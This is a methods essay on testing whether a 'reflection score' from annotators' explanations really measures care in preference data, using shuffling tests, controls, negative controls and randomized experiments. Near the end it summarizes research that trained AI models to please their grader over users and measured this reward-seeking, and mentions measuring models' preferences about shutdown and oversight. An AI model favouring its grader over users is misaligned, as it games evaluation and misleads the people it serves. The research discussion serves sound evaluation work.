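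A model can do poorly on new people even if it hadn't been recognising the old ones. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that splitting by person can make the training and test data differ systematically, which breaks an assumption behind the usual estimates of accuracy. People may also vary so much that the model needs data from more of them to learn a real pattern. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own data, but concluded that it couldn't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of split. The company has only 40 annotators, so it can't rule out this explanation.

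### Shuffling within each annotator

The company can test whether the score is related to the particular judgment by shuffling each annotator's scores among that annotator's own judgments and training a new model. Each annotator keeps the same set of scores, but the scores no longer match the explanations they came from.

| Reflection scores | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across all annotators | 0.640 | 0 |
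| Shuffled within each annotator | 0.622 | 0.018 |
| As recorded | 0.620 | 0.020 |

So 90% of the gain survives without any link between the score and the judgment it supposedly describes.

The remaining 0.002 could be noise. The company can check by repeating the shuffle 99 times. If every shuffled version has a higher loss than the real one, the result is significant at the 1% level. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The test assumes that, if the score had no link to the judgment, every order of an annotator's scores would be equally likely. That would be false if annotators wrote less and chose more carelessly as the day went on. In that case, the company should shuffle morning and afternoon scores separately.

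Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, proves an exact result for covariance, an unstandardised form of correlation. If $S$ is the score, $Y$ the choice, $A$ the annotator and $S^*$ the score after shuffling within annotators, then:

$$\text{Cov}(S, Y) - \mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(S^*, Y)] = \text{pCov}(S, Y \mid A)$$

The right side of the equation is the partial covariance, the part of the relation that remains after controlling for the annotator. Chaibub Neto shuffled the outcomes rather than the signal, which gives the same answer for covariance, but in a preference model, shuffling the choices would also break their link to the text of the responses. The equation doesn't hold for log loss, so the 90% only roughly separates the score's information about the annotator from its information about the judgment.

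The company can shuffle within narrower groups, such as judgments by the same annotator on pairs of similar length. Some confounding remains if the groups are too broad, and a group with only one judgment can't be shuffled. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (Berrett, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for confounds that are too numerous or too finely graded for groups. The method makes some shuffles more likely than others, so that the signal keeps its relation to the confounds. This requires a good model of that relation, and errors in the model can produce false positives.

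Some signals pass shuffling tests easily. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer when inserted into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. But all 50 probes did better than probes trained on labels shuffled within each position, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUC on average. Kaufmann and colleagues' simulated response times also did better than shuffled ones.

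### Adding the rivals to the model

If the company suspects a particular rival, it can add that rival to both the baseline and the model with the score:

| Added to both models | Loss without the score | Loss with the score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.640 | 0.620 | 0.020 |
| Recruitment wave | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.019 |
| Length of the explanation | 0.634 | 0.619 | 0.015 |
| Annotator ID | 0.612 | 0.610 | 0.002 |

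Recruitment wave explains almost none of the gain and annotator ID explains most of it. An ID written as text worked well for Orlikowski and colleagues but not in some earlier experiments, so the company may also want to try a trainable set of numbers for each annotator. Even if the model uses the ID well, the result doesn't show which of the annotators' traits matters. It could be their taste, their habits or a lasting tendency to think carefully, since the ID stands for all of these.

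Subtracting the rivals' influence from the signal before training can make a model look more accurate than it is. *Confound-leakage* describes a model that used features of people's speech to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. After the researchers subtracted the influence of age, sex, education and depression from every feature, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. They warn that the subtraction can leak information about the confounds into the features, so the improvement may be false.

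### Controls that do harm

Adding a control can hide a real effect. Suppose careful annotators notice a factual error in a response 80% of the time and hurried ones notice it 40% of the time. People who notice the error choose the accurate response 90% of the time, and the rest choose it 50% of the time. Careful annotators therefore choose the accurate response 82% of the time, compared with 66% for hurried ones. If the company adds a column for whether the annotator noticed the error, care no longer improves the predictions, even though it led more annotators to choose the accurate response by helping them notice the error.

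Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, explain that controlling for a mediator, a variable through which an effect passes, blocks the effect that the researcher wants to estimate. Controlling for something the mediator causes blocks part of that effect. Zoh and colleagues show that the correlations can be identical whether the control is a confounder or a mediator, so researchers can't detect the mistake from the correlations alone.

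Explanation length is a doubtful control for a similar reason. When the company added it, the gain fell from 0.020 to 0.015, perhaps because the score partly reflects length. But careful people may also write more, in which case controlling for length removes some of the care the company wanted to measure.

Controlling for a common effect of two things can create a false association between them. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put someone in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other. The false association can also reverse the sign of a real one. In an example from *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), the true coefficient is 0.20, but controlling for a common effect gives an estimate of −0.19.

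This could easily happen with preference data. Suppose reviewers approve a judgment if its explanation has a high reflection score or if they agree with the choice. Half of the scores are high, the reviewers agree with half of the choices, and the two are unrelated. Among approved judgments, the reviewers agree with 50% of the choices with high scores and 100% of those with low scores. If the model's inputs already include whether each judgment was approved, adding the score lowers the loss from 0.477 to 0.347, even though the score is unrelated to the choice. Training only on approved judgments would also create a false association, and the company might not realize that this controls for approval.

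Before adding a control, the company should therefore draw a diagram of what it thinks causes what. It can't just control for everything recorded before the judgment, because even an early variable can be a common effect of two unmeasured causes, as Cinelli and colleagues show.

### How noisy would the controls have to be?

A legitimate control may still be too noisy to remove all the confounding. Westfall and Yarkoni suggest repeating the analysis with a range of assumed reliabilities, then judging which are plausible. In one of their examples, two questionnaires' measures of agreeableness both helped predict drug use only if their reliabilities were at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data didn't support the claim that each measure contributed something of its own.

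Suppose the company worries about the gap in quality between the two responses. When one response is clearly more accurate, annotators have more to explain and are also more likely to choose it. A language model's rating of the gap serves as the control. After the company subtracts each annotator's averages, these are the correlations:

- Between choosing the more accurate response and the reflection score, $r_{Y1} = 0.12$.
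- Between choosing the more accurate response and the rated gap, $r_{Y2} = 0.30$.
- Between the reflection score and the rated gap, $r_{12} = 0.20$.

The gap fully explains the score's association with the choice if the reliability of the rating is:

$$\alpha_2 = \frac{r_{Y2}\, r_{12}}{r_{Y1}} = \frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.12} = 0.5$$

Correcting for other assumed reliabilities gives the rest of the curve:

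| Assumed reliability of the rated gap | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.049 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.036 |

A partial correlation of 0.064 corresponds to about 0.002 nats, roughly what the score still adds when the model includes the annotator ID. If the rating is no more reliable than a typical questionnaire item (about 0.4), the quality gap could explain the whole association. If its reliability is 0.8, most of the association remains. The break-even point, the rating reliability at which the quality gap would explain the whole association, doesn't depend on the reliability of the reflection score, because noise in that score shrinks $r_{Y1}$ and $r_{12}$ by the same proportion.

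The curve accounts only for random error in the controls the company has, not for confounds it never measured. The formula also comes from linear models. Zoh and colleagues caution that such results don't readily carry over to other models, so the formula is an approximation for yes-or-no choices.

### Outcomes that care shouldn't predict

Epidemiologists use negative controls to look for unmeasured confounds. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain that a negative-control outcome must be unaffected by the supposed cause but open to the same biases as the outcome of interest. If the supposed cause still seems to predict that outcome, something else is producing the association.

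Suppose 2,000 of the company's pairs differ only in British or American spelling. Thinking carefully shouldn't make anyone prefer "colour" to "color", but the annotators' backgrounds and habits could influence both their spelling preferences and how they write explanations. If adding the reflection score lowers the loss on these choices from 0.690 to 0.676, the score is probably measuring something about the annotators other than care.

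The spelling pairs can't help with the quality gap, because both responses in each pair are equally good. How often annotators click the left-hand response would also be a poor negative control, since careful annotators may actually click it less often.

Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result. Even then, *Negative controls* warns that an association with a negative control may come from a bias that doesn't affect the main result, such as a different measurement error, and that two opposing biases can cancel and hide a real problem.

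Bots and colleagues also describe another approach, which uses many negative controls to estimate how large false associations tend to be. The original study used 37 negative controls in one analysis and 67 in another. If the company had 50 outcomes that care shouldn't affect, and the score lowered the loss on them by an average of 0.015 nats, a gain of 0.020 nats on the real choices would be much less impressive. The method assumes that the biases follow a normal distribution.

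### What the reflection score might still measure

Shuffling the scores within each annotator produced strong evidence against the company's interpretation of the gain. If the gain had come mainly from information about how carefully people weighed each pair, the shuffle should have removed most of the gain.

The score could still measure a lasting trait, since some people may be more reflective than others. Shuffling wouldn't remove that trait, and the coin-toss test wouldn't distinguish it from a habit of pasting in the same phrase. But if reflective people tended to choose differently from unreflective ones, the score should have helped more with new annotators. It might still do so with several hundred annotators instead of 40, or reflection might affect people differently, making one person prefer detail and another brevity.

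The 0.002 nats that depend on the particular judgment could reflect care, the quality gap, or leakage if people write more when they feel they must defend an unusual choice. The score may also be a good measure of care that adds little predictive power because care has little effect on these choices. None of the six checks rules this out, so the company has no good reason yet to weight its training data by the score, but it also hasn't shown that the score is worthless.

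## Which checks need new measurements or experiments?

The company could test its reflection score by changing how carefully people judge and checking whether the score changes too. This is the most direct test of validity in Borsboom and colleagues' causal sense.

### Giving people more time and information

Suppose the company recruits 400 new annotators and gives each of them 16 pairs of short responses. One response in every pair contains a factual error. For each pair, the company randomly decides three things:

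- whether the annotator has 30 seconds or three minutes before choosing
- whether a note beside the pair gives relevant facts or equally many irrelevant ones
- whether the annotator then explains the choice in 40 words or 80

Annotators learn the required length only after they choose, so the length can't affect their choice. Each annotator judges two pairs under each of the eight combinations, so differences in annotators' education or habits can't explain differences between conditions.

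Recording only how long people take would be less informative, because a short time can reflect skill as well as haste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median time per pair of stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the data from one unusually fast annotator partly because that person was a professional reader.

Before collecting any data, the company writes down what each explanation of the score predicts:

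| Random change | Accurate choices | Score, if it measures considered judgment | Score, if it measures verbosity | Score, if it measures education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More time | More | Higher | Same | Same |
| Relevant facts | More | Higher | Same | Same |
| Longer explanation | Same | Same | Higher | Same |

If the score measures education, more educated annotators should score higher than others, but each person's scores should stay about the same across conditions.

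Suppose extra time raises the share of accurate choices from 62% to 74% but raises the average score by only 0.05 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15), while a longer explanation raises the score by 1.6 points. This would be strong evidence that the score mostly measures verbosity, however much it improved the predictions. If giving annotators relevant facts raised the score, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might just copy the facts into their explanations.

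*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) sets out rival predictions in a similar table. The study used a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. When a chatbot had already answered the same question, the site randomly chose between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored answer all at once. If people judge only the text, this shouldn't matter. If they take speed as a sign of competence, the instant answers should do at least as well. The same texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. A preference model could therefore predict these votes better by learning which answers were stored, even though that has nothing to do with the quality of the text.

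### When the experiment doesn't change what it should

Extra time might not make people more careful. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave everyone seven minutes before a group discussion of a political issue and varied how they spent it. Some answered a chatbot's questions about their views, some wrote down their reflections alone, and others watched an irrelevant video. A language model then rated the quality of the discussion. Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that watched the video, but solitary reflection brought no detectable improvement.

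Those ratings could have the same weakness as the reflection score, because the main analysis didn't adjust for the length of people's messages. But length can't explain why more of the chatbot users (30.1%) changed their rating of the policy during the seven minutes than the solitary writers (23.0%) or the video watchers (17.4%).

Incentives can also fail. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked suggestions from an AI, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to the results.

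The company therefore needs to check, without using the explanations, whether extra time helped annotators find the factual error. It could ask them to point out the error after they choose. If extra time didn't help, an unchanged score is weak evidence about what the score measures.

The experiment would cost $8,000 in pay, at $20 an hour and about an hour per person. The company should pay the same hourly rate in every condition, tell people beforehand that time limits will vary, and correct the factual errors for everyone at the end. It shouldn't train a chatbot on the hurried judgments or penalize annotators for them.

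### When people write their own prompts

Random assignment also matters for the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, imagine that each person has a choice they would make for every possible prompt and pair of responses, although we observe only a few of these choices. They give three conditions that together let us interpret patterns in the observed choices as causal:

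- **Consistency.** The recorded choice is the one the person would make if given that prompt and pair.
- **Unconfoundedness.** The prompts and responses that people see are unrelated to the choices they would make.
- **Positivity.** Every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

If $L(x, a, b)$ is 1 when a person would choose response $a$ over response $b$ for prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise, the conditions imply:

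$$\mathbb{E}[L(x, a, b)] = \mathbb{E}[L \mid X = x, A = a, B = b]$$

The left side is the share of the whole population that would choose $a$. The right side is the share that chose $a$ among people who saw this prompt and pair.

No dataset could contain more than a tiny fraction of possible texts, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also consider a weaker version of positivity. It assumes that a limited set of features, such as truthfulness and length, captures everything about the texts that affects people's choices. It then requires every combination of those features, rather than every text, to have some chance of appearing.

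Unconfoundedness fails easily when people write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask specialised questions and also like technical answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other people 30%, whatever the question. Experts write 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the everyday ones. The technical answer then wins 75% of the time on specialised questions and 35% on everyday ones. A model could easily learn that specialised questions call for technical answers, even though the difference comes entirely from who asked.

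If the company assigned questions at random to equal numbers of experts and non-experts, the technical answer would win 55% of the time on both kinds of question. Random assignment would also prevent educated annotators from getting higher reflection scores just because they ask questions that take longer to discuss.

Even with this check, experts and other people would still disagree, so an average of 55% would describe neither group. Features of the responses could still occur together, as when complete answers are also long. People may also have no real opinion about answers to questions they would never ask, which would add the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

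### What confounded prompts do to a reward model

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much correlated features matter, using responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They calculated each preference from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models on only the texts and preferences, using datasets in which the two features were correlated to different degrees.

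| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A test on similar data would have shown a loss of only 1.7 percentage points from the first row to the last, but the loss was 6.7 points when one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. The correlation in the original dataset was 0.63, so this isn't an extreme case.

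In another experiment, some annotators judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, and the reward model was conditioned on the annotator's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the prompt's type matched that objective. The two would often match if, for example, people concerned about harm wrote most of the harmful prompts. They compared a basic model with one whose training discouraged storing information about the prompt's type.

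| Prompts that match the objective | Basic model, matched | Basic model, mismatched | Adjusted model, matched | Adjusted model, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

Testing only on matched prompts would have made the confounded training data look better. The adjustment helped when the training data included at least some mismatched prompts. When it included none, the adjusted model did slightly worse than the basic one on mismatched test prompts, so a better model couldn't make up for the missing comparisons.

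The choices on mismatched prompts were synthetic, and the researchers knew each annotator's objective, which a company usually wouldn't know. The researchers suggest asking people for their reasons and collecting comparisons in which the two responses differ in only one feature.

### Asking people for their reasons

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used reasons given for preferences to separate a cause from something that merely accompanied it. In the paper's simulations, a robot handles one of two cubes, and handling the larger one is always preferred. In the training data for each task, the larger cube always has the same colour, so a reward model can predict every preference from colour alone.

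Each preference came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". The method turns the reason into a direction in the space of numbers that represents the robot's actions. It splits each action's score into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training then makes the first part predict the preference and keeps the remainder about equal for both actions, so colour is less able to affect the prediction.

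The table gives the accuracy of models trained on two tasks, before and after the researchers swapped the colours:

| Training | Picking up, usual colours | Picking up, swapped | Placing, usual colours | Placing, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 95.3% | 60.0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 94.0% | 62.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Reasons used to split the score | 99.3% | 82.0% | 100% | 94.0% |

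How the model used the reasons mattered much more than simply adding them to training, which hardly helped. When only a quarter of the preferences had reasons, the splitting method was still 78.3% accurate on the pick-up task with swapped colours.

These reasons were synthetic and always true, but people may not know why they chose something. In the study by Chen and colleagues, voters called the same text less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when it appeared all at once, so they gave reasons about the content for a difference that came from the display. Study rules can also shape what people write. Bharadwaj and colleagues told participants that they couldn't accept submissions without detailed justifications, so a long explanation may reflect a wish to get paid.

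Collecting reasons is slow too. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a judgment took just under a minute on average, and explaining it aloud took about five minutes more. Asking for spoken explanations on a quarter of judgments would raise the average to a little over two minutes per judgment.

The company has a written explanation for every choice, but the reflection score comes from those explanations, so they can't provide an independent check on it. They would be more useful for testing the annotators' stated reasons. If annotators say they rejected a response because of an error, the company can correct the error and show the pair to other annotators. If those annotators still reject the response, the error probably wasn't the main cause.

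### A different kind of measure

A second measure of care should have as little as possible in common with the first. The company could give annotators a short quiz about both responses after they choose. It should also measure the rival constructs, for example by recording each person's education and how much they write on an unrelated task. It can then make Campbell and Fiske's comparisons between traits and methods. Having another language model rate the same explanations would be much less useful, because both models might reward the same phrases.

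*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Researchers have used several kinds of prompt to find out what AI models prefer, with conflicting results. Hung asked eight models about the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, using five instruments. In some, the model chose between two outcomes. In others, it said how large a sacrifice it would accept, and in one it gave an exchange rate between outcomes. Hung asked every question five times with each instrument.

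Three models gave too few usable answers, so the main analysis covers five models. Hung split the variance in their scores. Differences between models' preferences that were consistent across instruments had a variance of 0.0279, while differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963, or 87.6% of the two combined. When Hung simulated models whose answers on all five instruments came from a single set of preferences, this share averaged 28%, so noise doesn't explain the result.

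The same figures show how reliable a model's measured preferences would be with $n$ instruments and $k$ repetitions of each:

$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{n} + \dfrac{0.3279}{nk}}$$

Here 0.3279 is the variance between repetitions, and $G$ is the share of variance in the measured preferences that another set of instruments would reproduce. With one instrument and one repetition, $G$ is 0.05, and unlimited repetitions of that instrument would raise it only to about 0.12. With five instruments and five repetitions, $G$ is 0.35. Doubling the repetitions raises it to 0.38, while doubling the instruments raises it to 0.52.

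Agreement between similar instruments was misleading. Asking a model to choose and asking it to predict its own choice gave results that correlated at 0.99, but the choices correlated at only 0.01 and −0.29 with the two instruments that asked what downside a model would accept. Hung notes that a reversed scale could have produced the −0.29, but that wouldn't explain the 0.01. The instruments may also measure somewhat different things, and the figures could be very different for human annotators.

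Even when different measures agree, they could all depend on something other than the intended construct. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) applied a standard method to AI models' scores on many tests and found a dominant "capability" behind them, but it appeared to be a proxy for model size. When Kearns represented size separately, the remaining capabilities were easier to interpret, and they predicted scores on new tests better than those from an existing method based on size and performance. Similarly, the quiz and the reflection score could agree without measuring care if both depend on reading ability.

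### Repeated judgments and different groups

The company can also ask annotators to judge the same pairs again a few days later, with their earlier answers hidden. Suppose the two sets of reflection scores correlate 0.70, but only 0.05 after the company subtracts each annotator's average. The stable part of the score then reflects differences between annotators, not how an annotator judged a particular pair.

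A low correlation wouldn't prove that the score is invalid, since people may really be more careful on one day than another. They don't always repeat their choices either, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Having the language model score each explanation twice would also help show how much of the change comes from the scoring.

The company should also check the score for measurement invariance. If $S$ is the score, $C$ is care and $G$ now stands for an annotator's group, invariance requires:

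$$P(S \mid C, G) = P(S \mid C)$$

Equally careful people should have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. Suppose native and non-native English speakers do equally well on the quiz, but their average reflection scores are 6.1 and 4.4. If the company weights judgments by the score, it will give non-native speakers' judgments 28% less weight on average, even though both groups seem to have been equally careful.

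The company can't observe care directly, so this check depends on the quiz, which may itself be harder for non-native speakers. Letting people take it in their own language would help. The company could also compare how much the score rises with extra time in each group. A difference in average scores wouldn't be enough to show bias, because one group might really have been more careful.

### Planting a known answer

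Researchers can also test a measure by deliberately creating the property it should detect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with AI models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wanted to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. To test their measure, they trained one copy of a model to please users, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. A sound measure should show which target each copy was trained to please.

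To measure this, they trained each copy further on invented documents. One set described a grader that prefers compact code and users who prefer longer code. Another set reversed these preferences. The researchers then compared how often the model wrote compact code after training on each set, and repeated the comparison for other pairs of targets.

On short programming tasks, the method identified the planted target for all three copies. When the grader's preferences conflicted with users', the copy trained to please the grader used the grader's preferred style more often, with a difference of 81 percentage points between the two sets of documents. On three other groups of tasks, the method still worked for the copies trained to please the grader or the leadership, but the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preferences over users' when they conflicted.

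Højmark and colleagues think the training didn't plant that preference firmly enough, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. This is plausible, since the training had moved the copy towards users. But a test that relies on a planted preference is less convincing if researchers can blame the planting whenever the test fails.

The test exposed a fault in an earlier version of the measure, which changed beliefs about one target at a time. That version gave about the same results for every target because the models assumed that the targets agreed. For example, a model trained to please the leadership inferred that the leadership would endorse a style required by European law. Højmark and colleagues found the fault because they knew what the right answer should be. They acknowledge that preferences planted with a small amount of training may be shallower than those that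 develop in ordinary training.

The company can't directly control how much care people take, though random time limits come close. It can test its analysis on simulated data. In one dataset, care would determine both the score and the choices, and in another, the length of the explanation would determine both. The analysis should distinguish the two datasets even if both produce a predictive gain of 0.020 nats. Success would show that the analysis can work under these assumptions, but not that real annotators meet them.

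### Optimising against the model

The company wants to use the score to weight its training data, so it should also test the resulting chatbot. It could train one reward model with weights based on the real scores and another with each annotator's weights shuffled among that annotator's judgments. It would then optimise a chatbot against each reward model by the same amount and compare the chatbots' answers. Hwang and colleagues similarly tested their learned rewards by training simulated robots on them. With swapped colours, the robots generally succeeded more often when the reward model had used reasons to split the score.

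People with plenty of time should judge the answers and check their facts, without knowing which chatbot wrote each one. The company should also measure length, confidence and other likely biases in the optimised answers, because Lamparth and colleagues proved that an audit on fixed data can miss a shift from one bias to another. If the chatbot trained with the real weights made just as many errors but wrote answers that were 40% longer, the weights would have favoured length without improving accuracy.

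This check needs the most resources, and it covers only the biases that the company thinks to measure and the amount of optimisation it tries. Success would justify using the weights but wouldn't show that they measure care, because weights that favoured experts' judgments might improve the chatbot just as much.

### What each claim needs

Researchers have used most of these checks separately, often in other fields or in simulations. Combining them into one protocol for preference data is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. The minimum standards in the table below and the experiment with time, facts and explanation length are also proposals.

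A company doesn't need to run every check. It makes sense to start with simulated data, which cost little, and to train new chatbots only if the cheaper checks give promising results. A company that only wants to predict choices can stop after the first row. The causal claim in the example has to be about care because annotators write their explanations after choosing, so the score can't cause the choice.

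| Claim | Minimum evidence | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The signal is useful for prediction | A lower loss than a fair baseline on new data from the setting where people will use it, with the signal available in time | The score improves predictions for new annotators and prompts |
| The signal is useful for training | Better outputs after optimisation than with a shuffled signal, without serious new biases | Careful judges prefer the chatbot trained with the real weights, and its answers are at least as accurate |
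| A proposed cause affects choices | Random assignment of the cause, with a check that the assignment changed it and little else | Extra time makes people more careful and changes their choices |
| The signal measures construct $C$ | The signal changes when $C$ changes and hardly changes when its rivals do; it agrees with a different measure of $C$ more than with measures of the rivals; and it works the same way in every group being compared | The score rises with time to think but not with required length, tracks the quiz more closely than wordiness, and treats equally careful groups alike |
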